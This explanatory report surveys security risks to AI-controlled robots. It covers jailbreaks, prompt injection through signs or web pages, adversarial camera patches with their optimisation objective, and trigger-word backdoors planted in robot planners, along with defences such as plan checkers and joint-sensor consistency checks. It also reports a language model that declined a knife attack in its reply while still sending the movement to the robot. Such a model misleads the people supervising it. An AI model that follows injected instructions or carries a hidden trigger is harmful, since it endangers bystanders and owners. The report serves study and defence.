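Because the attack depended on the cloud, Unitree could interrupt its spread by changing its own servers. A maker can't do this against an attack that works over Bluetooth alone, as UniPwn does, and such an attack can also reach robots that their owners keep off the internet. An article quoted in Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* describes a hijacked robot taking over a second one that was not on the network. A Slashdot reader objected that the article had combined several separate attacks, and the article is weak evidence whether or not that objection is right.

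### Why an average hides the danger

Suppose a company runs 10,000 robots, and an intruder has a 1% chance of taking over each of them in a given year. If the risks are independent, meaning that one takeover doesn't make another more likely, the company should expect 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 takeovers a year. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the total will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 95% of years.

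Now suppose that the only danger is a single flaw all the robots share, and that each year there is a 1% chance that somebody uses it to take over the whole fleet. The expected number of takeovers per year is 0.01 × 10,000, which is again 100, but the actual number would be zero in about 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 in the other.

The table also includes a fleet that the company has split into ten groups of 1,000, each with its own flaw and an independent 1% risk.

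| In one year | Independent risks | One shared flaw | Ten separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected takeovers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of no takeovers | practically zero | 99% | about 90% |
| Chance of losing 5,000 or more | below 1 in 10^7000 | 1% | about 1 in 40 million |
| Chance of losing all 10,000 | practically zero | 1% | 1 in 10^20 |

A company that reports only its expected losses would give the same figure for all three fleets. A fleet's record could be even more misleading. Over ten years, the fleet with independent risks will suffer about 1,000 takeovers, while the fleet with the shared flaw has a 90% chance of suffering none. A regulator or customer comparing the two records would probably choose the fleet with the shared flaw, even though it could fail all at once.

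Losing 10,000 robots at once is likely to be much more than 100 times as bad as losing 100, so an average probably understates the harm from a shared flaw. A taxi company can send staff to collect 100 stranded cars over a year, but it cannot collect 10,000 in an afternoon. An army that loses all its robots in one day may not get the chance to replace them. Insurers can pay for 100 takeovers a year out of that year's premiums, but a shared flaw can produce 10,000 claims in one year with no increase in premiums.

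A maker with one shared cloud service can concentrate its best security staff on it and repair it in a day, which may reduce the yearly risk well below 1%. If the risk fell to 0.1%, the expected number of takeovers would drop from 100 to 10, so sharing may be the right choice for vacuums. But a 0.1% chance of losing the whole fleet is still vastly greater than the chance if each robot's risk were independent, and the risk may not stay that low, because a larger fleet is a more attractive target.

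The 1% is only an illustration, and real fleets fall somewhere between the columns because some robots will be switched off or running a different version when the attack comes. Dividing a fleet helps only if the groups differ in whatever the intruder is exploiting. A stolen Shark certificate worked only within its own cloud region, but if SharkNinja had made the same mistake in ten regions, an intruder could have reached all ten by getting hold of one vacuum from each.

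## Can words, images or training data turn a robot's AI against its user?

An attacker can misdirect a robot without stealing a password or changing its software, because the model that chooses the robot's actions also takes in what the robot sees and hears. Suppose a warehouse robot is carrying a box when its camera picks up a printed sheet left on the floor. The model processes the picture on the sheet together with the worker's order, and the picture can change the robot's next movement.

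Li and colleagues describe how words and images can turn a robot's AI against its user. A vision-language-action model converts small regions of the camera image and the words of the instruction into the same kind of lists of numbers. It joins these lists into one sequence and computes the next movement from the whole sequence. Nothing in the sequence reliably marks which parts came from the user and which came from the scene.

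UniPwn relied on a similar confusion, but Unitree can fix that by rejecting Wi-Fi passwords that contain code. No such simple test works for a model, because it has to combine pictures and words to do its job. To follow the instruction "Put the cup next to the plate", for example, the model has to find the plate in the image before it can work out where the robot should move.

Four kinds of attack work through the model, and they need different kinds of access:

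| Attack | What the attacker has to reach |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The voice or text interface that ordinary users have |
| Prompt injection | Any place where the robot will read or hear words |
| Adversarial patch | The camera's view, plus a copy of a similar model or many answers from the real one |
| Model backdoor | The training data or the training process, and later a way to present the trigger |

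### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it do what its developers trained it to refuse. Because the user is the attacker, the attack usually endangers bystanders or the robot's owner. If a robot takes spoken orders from anyone, the attacker can be a passer-by.

Two studies from 2024 showed that jailbreaks work on robots. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) built an automated method called RoboPAIR and tested it on three systems. They had full access to Dolphins, a self-driving model from NVIDIA, and partial access to a wheeled Jackal robot that used GPT-4o as its planner. They could only speak to the third, Unitree's Go2 robot dog, which ran on GPT-3.5. They attempted seven harmful tasks five times each, for 35 attempts per system.

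When asked directly, Dolphins complied 5 times out of 35, the Jackal once and the Go2 three times. With RoboPAIR, all three complied all 35 times.

Success meant different things on different systems. Dolphins only had to write a driving plan that would be dangerous if a car followed it, whereas the Go2 had to perform the action. For the bomb-delivery task, the Go2 only had to walk forward one metre and sit down. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the model's refusals gave no protection, but much weaker evidence about how much damage a jailbroken robot could do.

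The same example shows why these refusals are hard to get right. Walking a metre and sitting down is harmless unless the robot has a bomb on its back or somebody is in the way. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb whoever is asking, but whether a robot should refuse a command depends on the situation. Robey and colleagues found that two much simpler kinds of jailbreak also succeeded in at least 30 of 35 attempts on every system. The researchers also got the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance, which the maker had left the model able to control.

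The other study, *BADROBOT* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the robot's model and could only talk to it. Zhang and colleagues wrote 277 harmful requests suited to a machine with a body. They found weaknesses in four published systems for controlling robots with language models and jailbroke a real robot arm. Existing chatbot jailbreaks had mostly failed on such robots, and the few that worked tended to produce threatening talk but no movement.

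They also found cases in which the model verbally refused a request but still produced the commands to carry it out. Asked to attack a person with a knife, GPT-3.5 Turbo apologised and declined, but the part of its answer meant for the robot's controller still contained the movement. Developers had trained the model mainly on conversation, so it refused more reliably in its replies than in its commands. Someone supervising such a robot by listening to its replies would think the safeguard had worked.

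GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so these rates should not be read as estimates for current robots. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey by Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), explains that a robot is harder to jailbreak than a chatbot because the attacker needs a plan the robot can execute as well as a model that complies. Older chatbot methods often fail because the plans they produce contain logical errors or call functions that the robot does not have. This has given robots some protection, but only because their planners were unreliable. A better planner will make fewer such mistakes in harmful plans too, so robots will become easier to misuse unless developers improve the planner's refusals at the same pace.

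Huang and colleagues also note that innocent rewording can change what a robot does. "Pick up the red ball from the table" and "grab the red ball off the table" may produce different behaviour. A maker who sees a robot refuse one wording of a dangerous request therefore learns little about whether it would refuse other wordings.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the model wrongly treats text or speech from the robot's surroundings as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need an account or have to be the robot's user. They might stick a label on a parcel, leave a sign in a corridor or play a recording near the robot's microphone. The user may have given an ordinary order and not know that the robot has received another.

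Makers cannot solve this by telling the model to ignore all writing, because a delivery robot should follow a sign that sends deliveries to the rear entrance and heed a "wet floor" warning. It has to work out which words around it to act on, and whose, with no equivalent of a password to confirm who wrote them. Forged signs can fool people too, but people usually notice when an instruction is absurd.

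An attacker may not need to be near the robot. Google DeepMind's planning model can search the web while it plans, so text from a web page can enter the same input sequence as the user's order. Whether the model acts on that text depends on its training.

Signatures, certificates and leases do not stop this attack, because after a successful injection the command really does come from the robot's legitimate planner.

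### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a printed image that an attacker has computed to make a model act wrongly when the image appears in its camera's view. The sheet on the warehouse floor would be one. A patch doesn't need to contain any words.

Let *a* be the action that the model would choose from the normal image, and *a′* the action it chooses when the patch is in view. For a robot arm, each action is typically a list of seven numbers, which set how the gripper moves, how it turns and whether it opens or closes. In a common version of the attack, the attacker looks for the patch *p* that solves:

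maximise over *p*: average of ‖*a* − *a′*‖²

The expression ‖*a* − *a′*‖² means subtracting each number in one list from its counterpart in the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. Suppose the correct action moves the gripper 2 centimetres forward, and the patch makes it move 1 centimetre back and 4 centimetres up. The differences are 3 and 4, so the result is 9 + 16 = 25. The attacker's computer repeatedly adjusts the patch's colours to increase this number. It averages the result over many images and tasks so that one patch will work in scenes the attacker has never seen.

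Any large error scores well under this formula, dangerous or not. An attacker who wants a particular movement can instead choose a target action and minimize the difference between *a′* and that target.

Computing a patch is easiest with a complete copy of the robot's model. Many companies do not publish their models, but they often start from a public model and train it further on their own tasks. An attacker can compute a patch on the public model and use it against the private one, as Wang, Xu and Li (2026) explain in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*.

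A patch can sometimes work on quite different models too, and *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible reason. To move a robot's arm towards a cup, a model has to find both the cup and the arm in the image. Patches computed only to cause wrong movements often looked like robot joints. The model seems to mistake the patch for the robot's arm and plan the movement from the wrong starting point. Just placing a picture of a robot arm in view raised one model's failure rate from 16% to 66%.

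Fu and colleagues therefore designed a patch to hide the real arm from the model and take the arm's place. They computed the patch using one version of OpenVLA, an openly available vision-language-action model, and tested it in a simulator on 11 other models performing tabletop tasks. The patch covered 5% of the image.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, computed patches on a model called FastWAM and tested them on four other models without using any information from those models. Two of the four were world action models, which also predict how the scene will change. In the simulator, each patch was a 25-centimetre square placed under an object the robot had to handle.

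*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents patches designed not to look suspicious to people in the room. They resemble ordinary pictures, whereas most patches look like coloured noise. One version of the method works without a copy of the model, as long as the attacker can send the model images and see which actions it returns. Its standard setting uses 204,800 queries to make a single patch. A maker who monitors its service ought to notice that many queries, but an attacker who owned the same robot might be able to run them in private.

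The table shows the share of tasks the robots failed. The first three rows come from simulations. In the last row, a real robot arm had to put a toy duck in a bowl, 20 times with a patch and 20 times without.

| Study | Model used to compute the patch | Models tested | Failures without patch | Failures with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | One version of OpenVLA | 11 others | 13% on average | 62% on average |
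| Liu and colleagues | FastWAM | Four others | 1–7% | 50–76% |
| Han and colleagues, by queries alone | The model under attack | OpenVLA and π0-FAST | 14.5–23.5% | 79–100% |
| Wang and colleagues | An earlier published patch method | OpenVLA on a real arm | 5% | 75% |

Patches can work on models that the attacker has never seen, but their success varies so much between models that an attacker who does not know which one a robot uses cannot count on it. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the patch made the other three versions of OpenVLA fail almost every time. Four versions of a model called UniVLA failed about 74% of the time on average, and four of another called CronusVLA failed only 21% of the time, compared with 8% without a patch.

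Some of the effect also comes from having any unfamiliar object in view. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a patch of random colours raised the failure rates of the four unseen models to between 8% and 24%. Most of the remaining increase must come from how they computed their own patch.

Liu and colleagues' patches were much less effective elsewhere on the table than beneath the object. In tasks with two objects, the researchers moved the same patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second. Robots then failed nearly every task, though in about nine out of ten failures they had handled the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore choose where to place a patch so that a robot mishandles one particular item while the rest of its work looks normal.

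Patches also work on real robots, although there are fewer measurements. Liu and colleagues printed their patches and disrupted a real robot's tasks with them. Han and colleagues tested a printed patch on a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm froze when they brought the patch into view, resumed when they took it away and froze again when they put it back.

Removing a patch therefore ends the attack, with no lasting effect on the robot. Most of these tests measure only whether the task failed, so a robot that misses a cup scores the same as one that hits somebody. A tabletop arm would most likely just spoil the job, but the same wrong movement could be much more serious in a robot lifting a patient. Attackers can also mislead other sensors, for instance with false satellite or laser signals.

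### Model backdoors

A model backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and sets off later with a chosen trigger. Attackers have several opportunities to plant one in a robot's model. Robot makers often train their models on demonstrations from many sources. Li and colleagues describe one widely used collection that combines about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions.

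In *MuTRAP*, a paper accepted for the 2026 IROS robotics conference, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University in New York state describe a backdoor they built for robots that use a language model as their planner. The attack targets a common arrangement in which many robots share one large model on a central server. Each robot adds a small set of learned numbers to its requests to adapt the model to a setting such as a kitchen or a warehouse. The attacker cannot change the central model or the robot, and can only supply the data used to learn these numbers or carry out that training for the customer.

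In most of the experiments, the researchers altered a tenth of the training examples by adding a trigger word to the instruction and harmful steps to the plan. They then trained the system to produce both normal plans for normal instructions and the harmful plan whenever the trigger appeared.

The researchers tested this attack on seven language models. With a trigger present, the planners produced the harmful steps 97–100% of the time. Without one, they behaved safely at least 99.4% of the time. The researchers also had a robot arm on a wheeled base carry out a harmful plan. It put a toy apple on a cutting board as instructed, then picked up a toy knife and made a cutting motion on a toy hand.

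A customer would have trouble finding this backdoor by testing how well the robot does its tasks. In a household simulator, the compromised planners completed slightly more tasks on average than the clean ones, for all five models the researchers compared. The difference is probably due to chance, because results for individual tasks varied widely in both directions, but a buyer comparing the two planners on performance might well pick the compromised one.

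A buyer would also be unlikely to find the backdoor by trying random words. When the researchers planted 20 hand-picked triggers, other words set off the harmful plan up to 40% of the time, so a buyer would soon have discovered the backdoor. When they instead used a computer to choose triggers that the model could tell apart from ordinary words, the rate fell to 1.6%. Al Nahian and colleagues add that many existing detection methods look for a single trigger with a single strong effect, so they would be less likely to notice a backdoor with many triggers.

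The attack is demanding because the attacker must gain access to the training and later get the trigger into an instruction. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers the first part realistic because many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party, as Patel (2026) reports in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*. As for the second part, the trigger can be very short, such as the two letters at the end of the command in the demonstration Patel describes. Li and colleagues' survey also covers backdoors triggered by an object in view or a position of the robot's own joints, so an attacker might not need to give the robot an instruction.

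All seven models were small by current standards, with at most about eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The results do not show that a planner with much stronger safety training would write the same harmful plans.

If a maker installs the same compromised component in every robot, the backdoor becomes a shared flaw like those in the previous section. Changing passwords or repairing the robot's ordinary software would not remove it, because neither changes what the model has learned. An attacker could also use this method to give the robot a secret loyalty, meaning hidden obedience to someone other than the institution it appears to serve.

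### Checking the plan before the robot acts

One defence is to have separate software examine the plan and stop the robot if a step looks dangerous. The check is the same whether a jailbreak, an injection or a backdoor produced the plan. In *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier checker, RoboGuard, which applies general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and removes plans that break those rules. They argue that checkers based on formal rules need carefully written rules and often do not carry over to new settings.

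PROTEA, from the same Binghamton group as MuTRAP, uses a second language model to judge whether a plan is harmful. Each step of a harmful plan can look harmless on its own. Patel gives the example of a robot that puts someone's medication in a cardboard box and later throws the box away. Throwing away an empty box would be fine, so the judge has to track what is in it.

PROTEA first filters out objects irrelevant to the plan. The judge then checks the plan one step at a time, using an up-to-date description of where everything is. If it labels a step malicious, the robot stops. Otherwise, another language model call predicts how the step will change the surroundings, and PROTEA moves on to the next step.

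For their test, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 household plans from a simulator and inserted harmful behaviour into some of them. They wrote 91 such behaviours, including pouring detergent into a glass and then into the coffee maker. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones.

They also tested a simpler checker that reads the whole plan once. With each of the six language models they tried as judges, at least 90% of the plans it flagged were harmful. But several judges missed a large share of the harmful plans, and bigger models were not consistently better. Patel quotes Shiqi Zhang, who worked on PROTEA, as calling the defence "reasonably accurate", but notes that the university's announcement gave no detection rate.

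Checking every step slows the robot down. An accepted plan of 20 steps needs 40 calls to a language model, while the simpler checker needs only one. If each call took half a second, the 40 calls would add 20 seconds to the job. That delay is probably acceptable for a robot clearing a table, but it is too long for one catching a falling glass.

False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than delay. Suppose one household plan in 10,000 is malicious and a checker wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. It will stop about 100 harmless plans for every malicious plan it checks. Many owners would switch it off before it caught a malicious plan. The 90% figure looks better because harmful plans are far more common in the test set than they would be in a home.

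A plan checker also depends on the description of the surroundings it receives. If a patch or a false reading has corrupted that description, the checker may approve a dangerous step that would be safe if the description were accurate. A vision-language-action model that goes straight from images to movements may never produce a written plan to check.

### Comparing the camera with the robot's body

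Wang and colleagues' defence against patches uses information that a patch cannot change, the readings from sensors in the robot arm's joints. Their software calculates where the arm should appear in the image from these readings, the arm's dimensions and the camera's position. It then compares the result with where the model's own processing of the image locates the arm. If the two positions are far apart, something in the image is probably misleading the model.

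The software then looks for the parts of the image that contribute most to the mismatch, leaving out the area where the arm really is. It blocks those parts from influencing the model, a few at a time, until the mismatch is small enough or the software reaches its blocking limit.

With the toy duck, the real arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. When Wang and colleagues switched on the defence, it detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the arm succeeded in 16 of them. In simulation, eight kinds of attack cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 0% and 10%. The defence raised it to between 40% and 75%, not far below the 53–78% achieved with no attack.

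The defence seems to have few drawbacks. It requires no retraining, and the robot's success rate without a patch stayed within three percentage points of its usual level. Wang and colleagues call the method lightweight in contrast to CertVLA, a defence that offers mathematical guarantees but has to run the robot's model several times for each decision. The company does need to keep the camera accurately calibrated, which may be easier for an arm bolted to a table than for a robot that walks.

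Attackers adapt to defences, so Wang and colleagues also designed patches using full knowledge of the check. The better these patches avoided detection, the less they disrupted the robot, until they did little more than random noise. This is encouraging, although the people who build a defence may not be the most motivated to defeat it.

The check can miss a patch that changes how the model sees an object without affecting how it sees the arm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect such patches to transfer less well between tasks. Liu and colleagues' patches, which disrupt whichever object the attacker puts them under, would be a good test, but Wang and colleagues did not try them. The check also relies on accurate joint readings, so it may fail against an intruder who has root access and can falsify them.

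## How can robots be stopped or misled without being taken over?

Robots depend on outside signals. A drone gets its position from satellites, a driverless car measures distances with reflected laser light, and many robots need a radio link to a person who can help. Someone who drowns out or imitates one of these signals can stop a robot or send it the wrong way without needing a password or a software flaw. Unlike an adversarial patch, this interference usually requires no knowledge of the robot's AI model. Robots also lose outside help by accident, as two fleets of driverless taxis did in San Francisco and Wuhan.

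### Jamming and spoofing satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver finds its position by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its location and the time. The signal travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the receiver can turn the delay into a distance. Four of these distances are enough to calculate the receiver's three coordinates and the error in its clock. The signals come from about 20,000 kilometres away and are extremely weak when they arrive, so even a small transmitter nearby can produce a much stronger one.

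An attacker can jam satellite navigation by transmitting noise on the satellites' frequency until the receiver can no longer pick out their signals. The robot then detects that it has lost its position. Depending on its design, a drone may hover, land or carry on by estimating its movements from cameras and motion sensors. Estimates from motion sensors alone get worse over time because small errors accumulate.

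In spoofing, the attacker transmits imitations of the satellite signals with slightly different timing, so the receiver calculates a false position and the robot navigates by it. Suppose a drone is set to hover over a field, and an attacker makes its calculated position drift north at 1 metre a second. The drone flies south at the same speed to compensate. After a minute it is 60 metres south of where it should be, although its readings show it hovering in place.

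Let *p* be the drone's true position and *e* the error the attacker has added. The drone steers until *p* + *e* equals its target, so it ends up at the target minus *e*. An attacker who controls *e* can move the drone without sending it a command, as long as no other sensor reveals the deception.

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study of military technology in Ukraine, cites experts who said that the accuracy of Excalibur, a precision artillery shell, fell from 70% to 6% under Russian electronic interference during Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Excalibur is not an AI-controlled robot, but like many drones it depends on satellite navigation. Russia has since fitted its own equipment with better antennas that make ordinary jamming largely ineffective, which has pushed Ukraine towards spoofing.

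Ukrainian engineers also use false positions as a defence. Their naval drones communicate through Starlink satellites, and a Starlink terminal needs satellite navigation to synchronise with the network. One of Molloy's interviewees in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* explained that the terminal's small navigation receiver is easy to jam. The engineers therefore feed it artificial position data so the drone can stay in contact.

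### False readings from laser scanners and motion sensors

A laser scanner, or lidar, sends out pulses of light and times their reflections. If a reflection returns after 200 billionths of a second, the light has travelled 60 metres there and back, so the object is 30 metres away. An attacker can shine a laser into the scanner so that a false pulse arrives after 100 billionths of a second, and the scanner will record something 15 metres away. Enough false points in the right pattern may make a driverless car brake for an obstacle that isn't there, and on a motorway the car behind might then hit it.

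An attacker can also hide a real object by swamping its reflections with stronger light. The car then detects no obstacle and keeps going, which is usually more dangerous than braking unnecessarily. Both attacks are hard to carry out on a moving car because the attacker has to keep a beam on a small sensor and get the timing right. Many cars also have cameras and radar, whose readings may conflict with the scanner's.

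Sound can make a robot's motion sensors register movements that never happened. A typical gyroscope chip contains a tiny vibrating structure that shifts sideways when the robot turns, and the chip measures the shift. A loud sound at the right pitch can also shake the structure, so a drone may register a tilt when it is level. Its motors then try to correct the tilt, which tips the drone and may make it crash.

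The false movement can look natural. Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second while a sound shakes it 5,001 times a second. Between readings, the vibration completes five full cycles and a thousandth of another, so the readings trace a slow swing that repeats once a second. Software that removes rapid vibration will leave this swing in. Distance limits the attack because sound fades quickly, and the robot's casing also muffles the sound.

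How long a robot can cope with false readings depends on how it stays upright. Sabouri estimates that corrupted sensor data can destabilise a four-legged robot in less than 50 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for a flying drone and over 500 for a wheeled robot. A wheeled robot can also stop where it is, while a walking robot has to keep its balance even to stand still. These estimates are rough because only 15 of the sources Sabouri graded are peer-reviewed work validated on four-legged robots, and much of the other evidence comes from cars and drones.

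Encryption does not help against attacks that use laser pulses or sounds, because the robot cannot check who sent them. Sabouri finds that protections for robots' communications are already in use, but most defences for their sensors are still experimental.

### Delayed and altered commands in remote surgery

Interference can also delay commands. If a surgeon is moving an instrument at 2 centimetres a second and the delays in the video and commands add up to half a second, the instrument travels another centimetre before the surgeon can stop it.

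*To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci et al., 2015) describes tests of such interference on Raven II, a surgical robot built for research. An operator at a console controls its arms over a network. The researchers interfered with the network traffic while people used the robot to move blocks on a pegboard, a standard training exercise for surgeons. When they delayed, dropped or reordered commands, the arms moved jerkily and became hard to control. They also altered the size and direction of movements, and in the most serious attacks overrode the operator completely.

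One of their attacks exploited a safety feature of Raven II, which stops automatically if a command would move an arm too fast or into a dangerous position. Bonaci and colleagues found that a single false message could trigger this stop, and that repeating the message could keep the robot from working at all. The stop protected the patient from violent movement, but a robot that freezes during an operation can also endanger the patient.

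Encrypting the commands and checking who sent them would defeat most of the altered and false messages. An attacker could still delay messages, because holding one back requires no key. The experiment is over ten years old and involved no patients, so it is poor evidence about the robots now in hospitals. Researchers still use Raven II to study this problem, as in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026).

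### Two outages that stopped driverless taxis

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there were designed to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, and according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day.

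Sometimes, however, a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for a reply. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

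A small increase in requests can cause a long delay. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 19 arrive each minute, cars usually wait only briefly. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by 5 a minute and reaches 300 after an hour, so a car that asks for help then will wait 15 minutes. These numbers are invented because Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car.

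Waymo recorded 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not continue without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Waymo also points out some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

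Only a small share of the stops were long, but these caused serious trouble. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city concedes that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

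Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in requests that stranded its cars had also slowed its hotline, delaying the people trying to get them moved. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake.

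During the outage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, were blocking roads (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries, though videos appeared to show that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis.

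*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose taxi stopped on an elevated ring road. Customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the fast traffic. The 20-minute journey took nearly two hours.

Baidu had still not published the cause of the stoppage or its repairs by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), even though its taxis had returned to parts of Wuhan in August. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a failure in their driving software. A commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), presents this explanation as fact and adds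 that the lost connection triggered an automatic stop. The explanation is plausible and fits the message in the car, but neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed it.

Both outages were failures, not attacks. A fire started the one in San Francisco, and police in Wuhan attributed theirs to a system failure. But the outages show that someone could stop a whole fleet without taking over any of the cars, by disrupting a service they all need. A maker could also cut off that service on purpose.

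They also show a weakness in the usual rule that a confused robot should stop. Stopping is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but a hundred cars stopped on busy roads are themselves a hazard, and the staff who could move them are likely to be overwhelmed.

Chinese regulators responded by freezing new robotaxi licences. According to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), they began issuing permits again after completing an industry-wide review in late June. A draft national standard would require driverless cars to handle a lost connection by themselves. Waymo now marks areas with a power cut so that its cars request confirmation less often. Both changes leave more decisions to the software on board, which makes the cars less dependent on a central service.

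### The choice between a jammable link and an independent drone

Drone designers in Ukraine face a similar choice, except that an enemy is trying to break the connection. Most small attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching the drone's camera feed through goggles. If a jammer drowns out the radio link, the pilot can't see where the drone is going or control it.

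Pilots first responded by changing frequencies. In 2023 most FPV drones used two frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy reports that by 2025 the drones operated between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and that neither side's jammers along the front could cover the whole range. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how jammers shrank during 2023 from equipment weighing several tonnes to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that a soldier can carry.

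A more thorough solution is to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jammers don't affect the cable, and it gives off no radio signal for the enemy to detect. The pilot can keep control all the way to the target, even inside a building or a basement. In January 2026 these drones typically had a range of 15 to 25 kilometres, though some Russian ones reportedly reached 65.

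The cable's spool adds weight, which makes the drone slower and reduces the explosive it can carry. The cable can also catch on trees. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, the drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot them down with shotguns. Electronic warfare still has a use, although Kostiuk and colleagues write in their summary that fibre-optic drones made it obsolete. They later call it essential in the same report, and one of Molloy's interviewees said that radio-controlled drones had not lost their relevance.

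The other solution is to let the drone finish the attack by itself. In the systems that Kostiuk and colleagues describe, a small computer with a camera takes over for the last few hundred metres, where hills or jamming often cut the radio link. Simple versions follow a high-contrast patch in the image. More advanced ones use a trained model to recognise types of object, so they can stay on the target when smoke or clutter partly hides it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* suggests that such guidance may be cheaper than a cable.

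| Design | Effect of jamming the radio | How long the pilot has control |
|---|---|---|
| Radio link throughout | The pilot may lose the drone | Until the link fails |
| Fibre-optic cable | None | Until impact, unless the cable breaks |
| Radio link, then on-board guidance | None on the final approach | Until the computer takes over |

On-board guidance resists jamming because the drone no longer needs the pilot, but for the same reason the pilot may be unable to stop it. If the computer takes over 300 metres from the target and the drone flies at 60 kilometres an hour, it will arrive 18 seconds later. If the targeted soldiers surrender in that time, or the targeted vehicle turns out to be an ambulance, the pilot may have no way to call off the attack.

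The larger the area the enemy can jam, the longer a drone has to fly without human control. At the same speed, a drone that has to cross 5 kilometres of jamming will be out of contact for five minutes. It will probably also have to find its own target instead of following one the pilot has already chosen, which is much harder and leaves more room for a fatal mistake. Better jamming therefore gives both armies a reason to make their weapons more independent.

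People still make most of the important decisions. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded in March 2025 that these systems did not typically find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Kostiuk and colleagues reported in February 2026 that human operators kept control over lethal decisions, though they described a race towards more autonomous weapons. Most ground robots in Ukraine still depend on an operator within line of sight, and unreliable communication is the main limit on their use.

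Before launch, an army can limit where an independent drone may fly, how long it may search and what it may attack. These limits may prevent many mistakes, but the army has to anticipate whatever the drone will meet. If the commander orders a ceasefire while the drone is out of contact, it will carry on with the attack.

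## How common are these weaknesses, and has anyone been harmed?

Robots have many published flaws, and an intruder can use most of them without touching the machine. There are far fewer confirmed cases of people using these flaws to do harm. In the best-known case, in 2024, intruders shouted insults at owners through their robot vacuum cleaners.

### The Robotic Hacking Community's database

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a free database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software that runs them. Modern Robotics reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, for instance over Bluetooth. Only eight describe flaws that require touching the hardware. To exploit the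 other 229, an attacker would presumably have to be able to run a program on the machine already or trick a user into opening a file.

Only 255 of the records are specific to robots, so the 79% mostly reflects other entries, such as AI software. The figures for the robot records alone are more useful here:

| Robot records (255 in all) | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open to attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
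| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Judged able to have serious effects on physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

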